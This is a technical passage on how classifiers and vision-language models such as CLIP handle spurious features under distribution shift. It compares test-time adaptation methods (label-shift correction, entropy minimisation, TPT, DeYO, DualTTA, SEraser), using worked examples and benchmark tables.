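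The estimate also depends on the working being informative. If convincing working were equally common in correct and incorrect solutions, the count of 26 could not be used to estimate the share of correct ones, and expectation-maximisation would stay at 95%. Unlabelled data therefore cannot help when every text is uninformative, which is when the feature would be most valuable. The method can help with a mixed batch, because it can estimate the correlation from the clear texts and use it to classify the ambiguous ones.

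*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a general version of this result. Its method labels the test inputs with a predictor that uses only stable features, then corrects for that predictor's error rates to recover how the unstable feature relates to the true label. With unlimited unlabelled data, any stable predictor better than chance is enough, provided that the two kinds of feature are independent given the label. With limited data, the predictor's accuracy also matters. The efficiency of its labels, relative to true labels, is the sum of its accuracies on the two classes minus one. This efficiency is 0.6 if the predictor is right 80% of the time on both classes, and 0.1 if it is right 55% of the time.

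### What the experiments found

The clearest demonstrations come from images. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The spurious feature was the patient's sex, which was easier to predict from the images (AUROC 0.973) than the disease was (0.861). They selected training images so that sex and disease matched 95% of the time, then built 21 test sets in which the match rate ranged from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points.

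The ordinary classifier's AUROC fell steadily as the test sets moved away from the training correlation, while that of classifiers designed to be invariant stayed roughly level. The adapted classifier matched the invariant ones when sex and disease were unrelated and did better than them as the correlation grew stronger in either direction. It estimated the new mix from batches of 64 or 512 images, and the larger batches brought it closer to a classifier given the true mix. The same pattern held for handwritten digits with colour as the spurious feature. When Sun and colleagues left out the calibration step, performance on the X-rays fell and a large gap opened between the adapted classifier and the one given the true mix, so poor calibration seems to harm mainly the estimate of the mix.

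*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports similar gains without needing labels for the spurious feature, though its method needs training data from several environments. In one synthetic test, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and the adapted model 89.2%, close to the maximum possible 90%. On photographs and drawings of objects in four styles, adaptation added only two to three points, and on a medical image dataset all the methods performed similarly once tuned. The large gains thus come from tests built to contain a strong, reversed correlation.

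The evidence is weaker for text. Sun and colleagues tested their method on two text benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is whether negation words are present. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether the comment concerns a minority group. The table compares average accuracy on these and two image benchmarks. A group is one combination of label and feature, and the change in the largest group's share roughly indicates how much the mix of groups shifted.

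| Benchmark | Largest group's share, training | Largest group's share, test | Ordinary training | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (text) | 49% | 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments (text) | 55% | 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 44% | 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds (birds) | 73% | 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

Adaptation improved average accuracy only on Waterbirds, where the mix of groups changed most. On MultiNLI, the mix barely changed. On CivilComments, the largest group became even more common, which favoured the ordinary classifier because it had specialised in that group. Neither text benchmark reversed the correlation, so these results don't show that adaptation would fail on text data where the correlation is reversed.

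The results for individual groups are mixed. When Sun and colleagues tuned classifiers for average accuracy on MultiNLI, the one with adaptation scored 56.6% on neutral sentence pairs with negation words, while the same kind of classifier without it scored 71.5%. As with the simplified grader, the method loses accuracy on a rare combination while improving on common ones. On CivilComments, the adapted classifier identified 71% of the toxic comments about minority groups, compared with 52% for the ordinary classifier, even though its average accuracy was lower.

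Sun and colleagues' method also requires training examples labelled with the spurious feature, so it can't simply be added to any finished model. When they hid about 94% of those labels and filled them in with a classifier's predictions, average accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 82.6% to 81.7%. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and worst-group accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that accuracy "barely drops".

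### Reasons to ignore the feature anyway

Unlike an invariant grader, adaptation has to estimate the correlation from a batch of inputs from one population, and a deployed language model often has only one input. A single solution pasted into a chat window provides almost no information about how reliable approving remarks are among similar users. Even 32 approving submissions would give the simplified grader an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and 256 would still leave about 5. Sun and colleagues' method can steady the estimate by pulling it towards the training mix, but with one input, a pull strong enough to matter would mostly restore the shortcut. A service that pools submissions from many schools has larger batches, but it estimates an average correlation that may be wrong for each school.

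The estimate can also be badly wrong if p(x | y, z) changes. Suppose the new school sets harder problems, so that only 50% of correct solutions have convincing working instead of 80%, while its users are still right 95% of the time. About 48.5% of the approved solutions would have convincing working. A grader that assumed the old rates would estimate that only 47.5% of the approved solutions were correct, and would treat the users' approval as nearly worthless even though it is good evidence. Sun and colleagues call the assumption that p(x | y, z) stays fixed a central weakness of their approach. The assumption becomes more plausible as z includes more of the factors that vary, but the mix is then harder to estimate. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this kind of adaptation, describes the sensitivity of label-shift methods to such changes as "precariously under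 explored".

*Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several spurious features at once, again using unlabelled samples from each new site. In *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023), the adjusted classifier generally performed better when it had a more accurate estimate of how often each label occurs with each value of the feature. The method assumes that the feature is observed, which is reasonable for a remark in a fixed place but less so for an attribute that is only implied by the text.

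Estimating the correlation helps even less when people can choose the feature strategically. If students learn that the grader relies on approving remarks, those with wrong solutions can add one, and the grader will pass more of them until its next estimate. Anyone who expects this should consider the worst case over all correlations. When the working is illegible, a grader that follows the remark gets 0% accuracy in the worst case, where every remark is wrong, while a grader that ignores the remark still gets 50%. Sun and colleagues' appendix cites a theorem by Veitch and colleagues for the setting in which the spurious feature does not affect the label-relevant content. In that setting, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk gives predictions that are independent of the feature within each label.

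A user may also want a verdict that leaves out their own opinion. Someone who asks a grader to check a solution they believe is correct already has that belief as evidence. A verdict based on the working alone gives them new evidence to combine with it. If the grader includes the user's opinion in its verdict and the user treats that verdict as independent confirmation, the user counts the same evidence twice. This happens even if the grader has estimated the user's reliability perfectly.

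Fairness requirements can prohibit using a feature even when it improves accuracy. Suppose 80% of the attorneys and 20% of the paralegals at a firm are men. A classifier adapted to the firm would multiply a man's odds of being an attorney by 4 and divide a woman's by 4. If the duties in a biography fit both jobs equally well, the classifier would give a man an 80% chance of being an attorney and a woman 20%. Those figures are accurate for the firm's staff as a whole, but a rule against using gender would prohibit this unequal treatment. Sun and colleagues accept that some uses of such a feature are problematic or forbidden, but they argue that people often want equal treatment because they want models to work well in populations with a different make-up, and that adaptation can achieve this. Even if it does, a woman could still object that a man with the same duties would have received a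 different prediction.

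## Adapting a model until its predictions are confident

Re-estimating a correlation requires training data that record the spurious feature or come from several environments. *Entropy minimisation*, a widely used way to adapt a model at test time, needs only the trained model and new, unlabelled inputs. It adjusts the model to make its predictions on those inputs more confident. This helps when confident predictions are mostly right, but a model that relies on a spurious feature can be very confident in the wrong predictions that feature causes.

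The *entropy* of a prediction is

H(p) = − Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50% prediction, 0.33 for a 90% prediction and 0.06 for a 99% prediction.

The usual argument for lowering entropy is that a good decision boundary should run through a gap between clusters of inputs. Moving the boundary away from the inputs makes predictions more confident, and if the clusters match the classes, it also makes them more accurate. Tent (2021) lowers entropy on batches of inputs by changing only the network's normalisation layers. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tent raised an image classifier's average accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1% on photographs degraded by noise,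 blur, weather and compression.

### Why this can entrench a shortcut

With two classes, let p be the probability of the first class and a its log-odds. Then

dH/da = −a p(1 − p).

A gradient step that lowers the entropy therefore raises a if a is positive and lowers a if a is negative. On a single input, the step strengthens whatever the model already predicts. An answer can change only because inputs share weights, so a step taken for one input affects the others.

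The simplified grader from the previous section computes the log-odds that a solution is correct as 1.39w + 2.94r, where w is +1 for convincing working and −1 for unconvincing working, and r is +1 for an approving remark and −1 for a disapproving one. At the school where approval was a bad sign, the grader passes all 100 approved solutions, although only 26 had convincing working and only 10 were correct.

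Each solution changes each weight by the product of a p(1 − p), the feature's value and the step size. The factor a p(1 − p) is 0.056 for a solution with convincing working and 0.224 for one without, because the grader is less certain about the second kind. With a step size of 0.01, the 100 solutions together raise the weight on the remark from 2.94 to 3.12 and lower the weight on the working from 1.39 to 1.24. The grader becomes more confident by relying more on the users' opinions, which are usually wrong at this school.

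Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. They call an input *harmful* if adapting to it shrinks the gap between the average log-odds of the two true classes. An input with features v(x) and predicted class ŷ (+1 or −1) is harmful if

ŷ v(x) · (μ₊ − μ₋) < 0,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of the test inputs in each true class. The reason is that a step adds a positive multiple of ŷ v(x) to the weights, which changes the gap by the same multiple of this product.

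A low-entropy example can still be harmful. Suppose that half of all solutions at the school are correct and that approving and disapproving remarks are each wrong nine times in ten. The difference μ₊ − μ₋ is then 1.2 for the working and −1.6 for the remark. An approved solution with convincing working gives 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so it is harmful even though the grader is 98.7% confident.

The same pattern appears in a real model on Waterbirds, an image dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues sorted the images in the worst group by entropy and found that the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model showed that its confident correct predictions depended mainly on the bird, while its confident errors depended more on the background. They also cite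 *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), in which Zhao and colleagues found that conventional adaptation methods did poorly under strong shifts in a spurious correlation.

### Test-time prompt tuning

A deployed model may have only one input to adapt to, and minimising the entropy of that one prediction would merely sharpen it. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, get around this by making many versions of the input, which they call views. Their method, TPT, was designed for CLIP, which turns an image into one vector and a description of each class, such as "a photo of a landbird", into another. CLIP picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The words "a photo of a" enter the model as four vectors, and TPT adjusts those while leaving the model's weights alone. For each image, it does the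 following:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped and resized copies of the image and add the original, for 64 views.
2. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
3. Average the predicted probabilities of the kept views.
4. Take one gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of that average.
5. Classify the image with the tuned prompt.

If S is the set of kept views, the objective is

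minimise H(p̄), where p̄ = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} p_i.

The average has low entropy only if the kept views are confident and agree, so Shu and colleagues present the objective as a way to make predictions consistent across views. They discard uncertain views because a random crop may have cut out the object. On four variants of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, TPT raised the average accuracy of one version of CLIP from 57.2% to 60.8%. The largest gain, from 47.9% to 54.8%, was on photographs chosen because an ordinary classifier misclassifies them.

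But a consistent prediction is not necessarily invariant to a spurious feature. Cropping changes how much of the background a view contains, but the objective doesn't identify the background as the part to ignore. The filter uses confidence to select the views on which the prompt is tuned. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states the premise that confident views show the features that matter and uncertain views show the spurious ones. This is plausible when the background gives little information about the class, since a crop of empty sky should leave the model unsure, but it fails when the background is a strong cue.

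Take a photograph of a landbird over water, with two crops that show mostly water and one that shows mostly the bird. Suppose the method keeps the two most confident views, and that the step happens to lower the log-odds of "landbird" by 1 in every view:

| View | Probability of "landbird" | Entropy | Kept? | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly water | 0.10 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.04 |
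| Water and a wing | 0.15 | 0.42 | Yes | 0.06 |
| Mostly bird | 0.70 | 0.61 | No | 0.46 |

The filter drops the only view that gives the right answer. The other two average 0.125, with an entropy of 0.38. The step lowers the average to 0.05 and the entropy to 0.20, so the method meets its own objective. But because all views share the prompt, the step also makes the dropped view give the wrong answer.

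Removing the filter wouldn't correct the prediction for this photograph. The average of all three views is 0.32, which still favours "waterbird", so lowering its entropy would push the prediction further towards that wrong label.

Ma and colleagues compared CLIP with and without TPT on Waterbirds and on two sets of generated pictures that place animals in unusual surroundings. TPT lowered worst-group accuracy on two of the three:

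| Test set | Worst group, CLIP alone | Worst group, with TPT | Average, CLIP alone | Average, with TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.04% | 34.38% | 67.67% | 66.88% |
| CamelDeer | 66.40% | 55.33% | 83.20% | 77.67% |
| SpiderCrab | 42.00% | 72.53% | 66.00% | 83.53% |

The gain on SpiderCrab is larger than the two losses combined, so TPT does not always strengthen shortcuts. When Ma and colleagues masked the background, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 87.2% on CamelDeer and 90.4% on SpiderCrab. Spiders and crabs were therefore only slightly easier to recognise without the background, too little to explain why TPT hurt accuracy on CamelDeer and helped so much on SpiderCrab. TPT's effect should depend on whether crops of the animal produce more confident predictions than crops of the background, and a user without labels can't tell whether the more confident crops are the right ones.

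### How much the filter and the gradient step contribute

The single gradient step may matter less than the example suggests. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) rebuilt the procedure that TPT and its successors share and varied one stage at a time. On the ImageNet photographs that fool ordinary classifiers, choosing the views accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, the method of combining them for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03. They used the published settings but not the original methods' code.

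They then looked at errors that a better choice of views could have fixed, where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one view was right. These made up 49 to 73% of all errors. Entropy separated correct views from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.788 over all images, but only 0.503, about chance, on the fixable errors. Selecting views by entropy got 20.15% of those images right, compared with 17.17% for random selection and 84.03% for a selector that used the true labels.

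These tests did not target a known shortcut, and a strong one can push the AUROC below chance. In the landbird example, the correct view has the highest entropy of the three, so the AUROC within that image is zero. Sukumar and Thayasiyam explain why refining the entropy formula would not help much. Entropy and similar scores stay the same if one swaps the class names, so they measure how concentrated a prediction is, not which class it favours or why.

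Even a step that leaves the answer unchanged can do harm by raising the model's confidence in it. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) warns that minimising entropy over views can produce over-confident wrong predictions. *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) also describes selection by entropy alone as unreliable, because the model may be focusing on unwanted parts of the image. It therefore weights every view instead of discarding most of them. In the landbird example, this would keep the third view, but it would help only if that view received most of the weight.

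### Checking what a confident prediction depends on

Lee and colleagues' method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), adds a second measurement to entropy. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and runs the model again. Shuffling breaks up the shape of the bird but leaves local colours and textures, so a patch of water still looks like water. If ŷ is the class the model originally predicted, x the image and x′ the shuffled version, the score is

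PLPD = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x′),

the *pseudo-label probability difference*. If the probability of "waterbird" only falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the shape of the bird contributed little, and the image is a poor one to learn from. If it falls to 0.45, the shape mattered. DeYO adapts only to images with low entropy and a high score, and gives more weight to those that do best on both. The equivalent test for the grader would be to shuffle the steps of a solution and see whether the verdict changes.

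DeYO doesn't need anyone to label the background, but someone must decide that shape is the label-relevant content, which makes it less general than its use of unlabelled data suggests. If every waterbird picture carried a photographer's signature, shuffling could break up the signature too, and a prediction based on it might pass the test. The test could also reject good predictions in tasks where texture is relevant. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* that DeYO chooses which predictions to learn from but doesn't correct them, so early answers may still depend on the shortcut until enough updates have accumulated.

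Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that only about 60 to 70% of the images that DeYO selected had correct predictions. Their method, DualTTA, adds a second edit, which should leave the class unchanged. It alters the mean and spread of the numbers in an early layer of the network, which roughly changes the image's colour, contrast and texture. The two edits sort the images into groups:

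- *Likely correct*: the probability of the predicted class falls by more than 0.4 after shuffling, and by less than 0.7 after the change of style.
- *Likely incorrect*: it falls by less than 0.4 after shuffling, and by more than 0.7 after the change of style.

DualTTA ignores images that fit neither description. It minimises entropy on the first group and maximises it, with half the weight, on the second, which makes the model less confident in doubtful predictions. In a test on 50,000 images with added noise, 71% of the predictions in the first group were right and 82% of those in the second were wrong.

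Both teams measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on ColoredMNIST, a version of the coloured digits described earlier. They started from ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. The methods they compared included EATA and SAR, successors to Tent that adapt only to images for which the model's predictions have low entropy.

| Method | Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues | Waterbirds, Nguyen Phuong and colleagues | ColoredMNIST, Lee and colleagues | ColoredMNIST, Nguyen Phuong and colleagues |
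|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.90% | 62.90% | 20.05% | 20.14% |
| Tent | 54.14% | 54.99% | 9.80% | 8.99% |
| EATA | 52.38% | 52.18% | 17.98% | 17.59% |
| SAR | 53.41% | 53.59% | 12.36% | 11.82% |
| DeYO | 73.92% | 71.98% | 67.39% | 65.59% |
| DualTTA | – | 72.53% | – | 68.82% |

All three methods that rely on entropy alone lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets, and the two teams' figures agree closely. Another team also reproduced DeYO's improvement. DualTTA's advantage over DeYO is less certain, because its 0.55-point lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the 1.94-point difference between the two papers' results for DeYO.

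The lead was larger on ColoredMNIST, at 3.23 points, possibly because the second edit changes an image's colours, which directly disturbs a shortcut based on colour. But water is still recognisable when its contrast is altered, so a prediction based on the background could stay the same under both edits, in which case DualTTA would put the image in neither group and learn nothing from it. Most of the improvement on ColoredMNIST seems to come from choosing better images. When Nguyen Phuong and colleagues left out the step that maximises entropy, average accuracy fell only from 82.12% to 80.65%, still above DeYO's 77.98%.

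### What the corresponding methods for text optimise

Shu and colleagues suggested extending prompt tuning to large language models, and said the interesting part would be finding an objective that suits the model and the task. Entropy seems to be a poor candidate, because *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that minimising it can make a language model worse. The paper attributes this to the fact that each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, which an objective designed for a single classification ignores.

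Their own method, TLM, trains the model to predict the user's input. The objective is the input's *perplexity*,

P(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where x_t is the t-th of T tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. TLM lowers this number with gradient steps on a small set of added weights, and concentrates on the inputs with the highest perplexity because the model learns more from them. Hu and colleagues report improvements of at least 20% over the original models in adapting to specialised fields.

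It isn't obvious why learning to predict questions should improve the answers. For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of the right answer y is approximately

η ∇log P(x) · ∇log P(y | x),

where P(x) here is the probability of the input, not its perplexity. The answer becomes more likely if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues assume that they do when question and answer are closely related in meaning. They checked this on 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs from specialised fields, and it held for 98.75% of the batches.

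That check doesn't show whether adaptation corrects a shortcut. The grader has to become more likely to give the right verdict on submissions where the user's remark contradicts the working. If those submissions are a minority of the batch, the average effect can be positive while the effect on them is negative. The objective also doesn't distinguish the remark from the working, since both are text to predict. A model can become better at predicting both without changing how much its verdict depends on either.

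Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, use no gradient steps. Their system rewrites each question in several styles and collects the answers. For questions with a single right answer, the good example is the lowest-perplexity answer among those that match the majority vote, and the bad example is the lowest-perplexity answer among the rest. The model describes the difference between the two as written rules about what to do and what to avoid, and the system retrieves the relevant rules for later questions. One rule, from a problem about Henry sharing pizzas with three friends, is to count Henry as well.

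This selects for agreement and confidence, much as TPT does, and has a similar weakness. The rewrites are meant to preserve the question's meaning, so they would normally keep the user's opinion too. If that opinion sways most of the answers, the system could store the shortcut as a rule and apply it to later questions.

No study appears to have measured whether lowering input perplexity, or storing rules in this way, makes a language model rely less on a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues include text, alongside images and audio, in their comparison of adaptation methods, but they study classifiers under naturally occurring shifts. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on the grader, by adapting it on unlabelled submissions in which the remarks are usually wrong and comparing its AUROC on further submissions of that kind before and after adaptation.

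## Tuning a prompt to ignore misleading features

TPT raises CLIP's confidence, which can entrench a shortcut. *SEraser* (short for "Spurious Feature Eraser") also tunes the prompt separately for each image, but it tries to weaken the shortcut by lowering CLIP's confidence. It gives CLIP only the part of the image that should not decide the answer, such as an empty beach, and adjusts the prompt to make "spider" and "crab" about equally likely. CLIP then classifies the whole photograph with the adjusted prompt. Ma and colleagues first circulated the method in 2024 as "Invariant Test-Time Adaptation" and published it under its present name at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025.

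### Whether CLIP already has the right features

A prompt contains only a few adjustable vectors, so tuning it on one photograph is unlikely to teach CLIP what a spider looks like. The method assumes that CLIP can already recognise the spider but gives more weight to the background. The SpiderCrab results support this assumption. When Ma and colleagues masked the background in pictures of spiders on beaches, CLIP's accuracy rose from 42% to 90%. Average accuracy over both animals was 91.4%, so CLIP had not simply switched from favouring crabs to favouring spiders.

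One of their pictures, a deer in a desert, shows how a background can outweigh the animal:

| What CLIP receives | Prediction | Log-odds of "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| The deer alone | Deer, 97% | +3.48 |
| The desert alone | Camel, 99% | −4.60 |
| The whole picture | Camel, 81% | −1.45 |

Adding the two parts' log-odds gives −1.12 for the whole picture, or a 75% chance of "camel", close to the actual 81%. But the sum isn't always this close. In a picture of a crab on a fishing net, CLIP gave "crab" 76% for the animal alone and "spider" 60% for the net alone. Adding the log-odds would give "crab" 68%, yet CLIP gave "spider" 56% for the whole picture. A background made neutral on its own may therefore still affect the prediction when combined with the animal.

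Other work on CLIP also supports the premise. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) measured which class CLIP favoured for the background or other irrelevant region in 1,500 images, and found that it tended to favour the same class for the whole image. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's image vectors improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, again without retraining.

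Masking gives weaker support on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.0% to 51.5%, about the same as random guessing. CLIP may be poor at telling these birds apart, or the blank area left by masking may itself bias predictions toward one class. Wu and Cai's results suggest that the blank area is at least part of the problem. They adjusted each background until it was equally similar to "waterbird" and "landbird", then put the original bird back. With a larger version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 71.6% on these images, compared with 56.5% for the bird on a blank background and 33.9% on random noise.

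### What the method optimises

If v is CLIP's vector for the image and t_k its vector for the description of class k, the probability of class k is

p(k | x) = exp(cos(t_k, v)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(t_j, v)/τ),

where the cosine measures similarity and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities respond to it. An *auxiliary image* x_e contains what should not decide the answer. SEraser tunes the prompt to minimise the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the prediction on x_e and the uniform distribution over the K classes:

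L = Σ_k p(k | x_e) log [ p(k | x_e) / (1/K) ] = log K − H(p).

For predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It falls to 0.020 at 0.6 and 0.4, and to zero at 0.5 each. The loss equals log K minus the entropy, and log K is constant, so lowering the loss raises the entropy, whereas TPT lowers it.

With two classes, the log-odds are (cos(t₁, v) − cos(t₂, v))/τ, which is zero when the background is equally similar to both descriptions. Tuning the prompt changes the description vectors but not the image vectors. For the deer in the desert, a complete correction would remove the background's contribution of −4.60 to the log-odds. If the deer's own contribution stayed at +3.48, CLIP would then give "deer" a probability of 97%.

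The gradient is small when the shortcut makes the model very confident. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds a is a·p(1 − p), which is 0.198 for a 90% prediction but only 0.045 for a 99% prediction. Unless the optimiser rescales the gradient, the update from the desert background would therefore be less than a quarter the size of the update from a less misleading one.

SEraser could also reach zero loss without learning anything useful, by making the two descriptions identical. CLIP would then be undecided about both the desert and the deer. To prevent this in the tests with marked backgrounds, Ma and colleagues also minimised the entropy of the prediction on the part they wanted to keep, and applied random distortions to the images. The entropy term has the same weakness as TPT, since it reinforces a wrong answer if CLIP misclassifies the object without the background.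 CLIP misclassified nearly half the images in the worst group of Waterbirds when their backgrounds were masked.

A uniform target is also appropriate only if the classes are equally common. If 80% of the birds in some application were landbirds, an uninformative background should leave the probability of "landbird" at 80%. Forcing it to 50% would subtract log 4, or about 1.39, from the log-odds of "landbird", and the classifier would make more errors on ambiguous birds. The best risk-invariant predictor described earlier accounts for how common each class is.

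### Results when the background is known

Ma and colleagues used three sources of auxiliary images:

- *Marked backgrounds.* A segmentation model finds the object, standing in for an expert who marks the irrelevant area, and everything else becomes the auxiliary image.
- *Patches.* The method divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the four corner patches, on the assumption that a small fragment shouldn't settle the answer.
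- *Reference images.* The method searches other datasets for the most similar images that belong to none of the classes, such as aircraft when the task is to classify birds.

They used marked backgrounds on Waterbirds, CamelDeer and SpiderCrab. The table compares SEraser with masking, which blanks out the same background and tunes nothing.

| Test set | Measure | CLIP alone | Masking | SEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
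| Waterbirds | Worst group | 40.04% | 51.53% | 65.25% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 67.67% | 71.97% | 78.24% |
| CamelDeer | Worst group | 66.40% | 87.20% | 91.60% |
| CamelDeer | Average | 83.20% | 93.60% | 95.67% |
| SpiderCrab | Worst group | 42.00% | 90.40% | 94.67% |
| SpiderCrab | Average | 66.00% | 91.40% | 95.33% |

Masking is the fairest comparison because it uses the same information about where the background is. On the generated pictures, masking provides most of the gain, with 48.4 of the 52.7 points in SpiderCrab's worst group and 20.8 of the 25.2 in CamelDeer's. Tuning the prompt adds only about four points to each. On Waterbirds, masking adds 11.5 points and tuning the prompt adds another 13.7. This is probably because masking replaces the real background with a blank area that can itself mislead CLIP, while SEraser classifies the original photograph.

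The results for other models on Waterbirds are mixed. With a larger version of CLIP, SEraser raised worst-group accuracy from 32.87% to 58.88% and average accuracy from 83.71% to 87.78%. With BLIP-2, another vision-language model, average accuracy fell from 57.65% to 55.56%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.19% to 34.74%, but masking did slightly better at 35.05%. Both methods left that group well below the 50% expected from guessing, so BLIP-2 may lack usable features for telling these birds apart, in which case ignoring misleading features would help little.

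The generated test sets favour any method that ignores backgrounds. Ma and colleagues built them by choosing two animals that a model might confuse and swapping their usual surroundings, so that camels appeared on grassland and deer in deserts. They generated the pictures with tools such as DALL-E and Midjourney, then discarded those that didn't meet their criteria, for example because the animal was missing. Every background therefore suggests the wrong animal, so the test can't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring backgrounds that help.

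Making new pictures made sense because CLIP's training data come from the web and may include the images in older benchmarks, or very similar ones. But generated pictures may be unusually easy to segment, with one clear animal against a distinct scene. The two sets also cover only four kinds of animal.

Comparisons with figures from other papers are unreliable, even when the benchmark has the same name. Wu and Cai report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 41.5% for the smaller version of CLIP without any correction, close to the 40.04% above, but 45.3% for the larger version, compared with 32.87% above. In *SAGE* (2025), the smaller version had an average accuracy above 91% with every method tested, compared with 67.67% here, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 46.0%.

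Wu and Cai's own method, which neutralises the background, raised worst-group accuracy on the smaller version of CLIP from 41.5% to 50.2% but lowered average accuracy from 69.1% to 61.1%. SEraser raised both on the same model, and by much more. The results don't contradict each other, because Wu and Cai's method changes the image while SEraser changes the prompt, but the difference makes an independent replication of SEraser's result more important.

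### When nobody has marked the misleading part

In the tests above, the method is given the location of the background. Lu, Pan and Wang (2025) object in *Think Twice* that many methods for CLIP need prior knowledge or annotations of the spurious correlation, which are often unavailable in practice. Ma and colleagues argue that their method is flexible because it needs only candidates for the misleading part, and nobody has to identify the label-relevant content. But when the candidate is "everything except the bird", finding it requires finding the bird, which is the label-relevant content.

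Patches and reference images avoid this requirement. The table shows accuracy on photographs from three standard image collections, mostly from classes that Ma and colleagues selected as difficult:

| Test set | CLIP alone | Corner patches | Reference images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.2% | 42.4% | 41.2% | 42.8% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 12.1% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 42.1% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

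The gains are large on the first two sets, though SEraser wasn't always the best method. RoboShot, which edits CLIP's internal vectors, reached 49.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, and TPT also reached 49.7% on ImageNet-A.

These gains may not come from ignoring spurious features. Ma and colleagues also tested patches from random places instead of the corners, so that some would include parts of the object. Accuracy stayed at 42.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, changed little on ImageNet-A and rose to 30.9% on CUB-200, higher than with corner patches and reference images combined. Their explanation is that the loss is a soft constraint, which discourages quick decisions based on any small part of an image, relevant or not.

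Another explanation is that SEraser corrects a general bias toward certain class names. Suppose CLIP tends to predict "crow" rather than "raven" for almost any dark shape. Making its predictions on arbitrary fragments more uniform would weaken that bias, so accuracy on ravens would rise even if no background had misled the model. Testing only on difficult classes would make the gain look larger, because it would include the classes the bias hurts and leave out any loss on the classes it favours. Tuning the prompt on plain grey images and reporting accuracy on all classes would each help to separate the two explanations.

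### What an auxiliary input would be for text

The obvious auxiliary input for the grader is a submission that contains the user's remark but no working. For the biographies, it would be a text with names and pronouns but no job duties, and for multiple-choice questions, lettered options with no text beside them. One could then tune a prompt made of vectors until the model's answers to these inputs were uniform.

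But a text with its relevant part removed isn't always neutral. A good grader should fail a solution with no working, whatever the user thinks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar problem in a task where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the model tends to say yes, apparently because the two texts match. A filler such as "working omitted" might be better for the grader, but somebody would have to check that the model treats it as missing information and not as an error.

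Prompt tuning also has wider effects in a language model than in CLIP, where the tuned prompt affects only the class descriptions, so the image vector stays the same. A language model processes the prompt and the submission together, so tuning the prompt could change how it processes the working as well as the remark.

A simpler correction, which needs no gradient steps, is to divide the grader's odds for the full submission by its odds for the same submission with the working omitted. Suppose the grader gives a 95% chance of correctness (odds of 19 to 1) when it sees only an approving remark, and 83% (19 to 4) when it sees the full submission. Dividing gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, which is what the working alone justified in the earlier example. This is exact only if the log-odds from the remark and the working add up, and correct and incorrect solutions are equally common. The example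 of the crab on the net shows that the first condition can fail.

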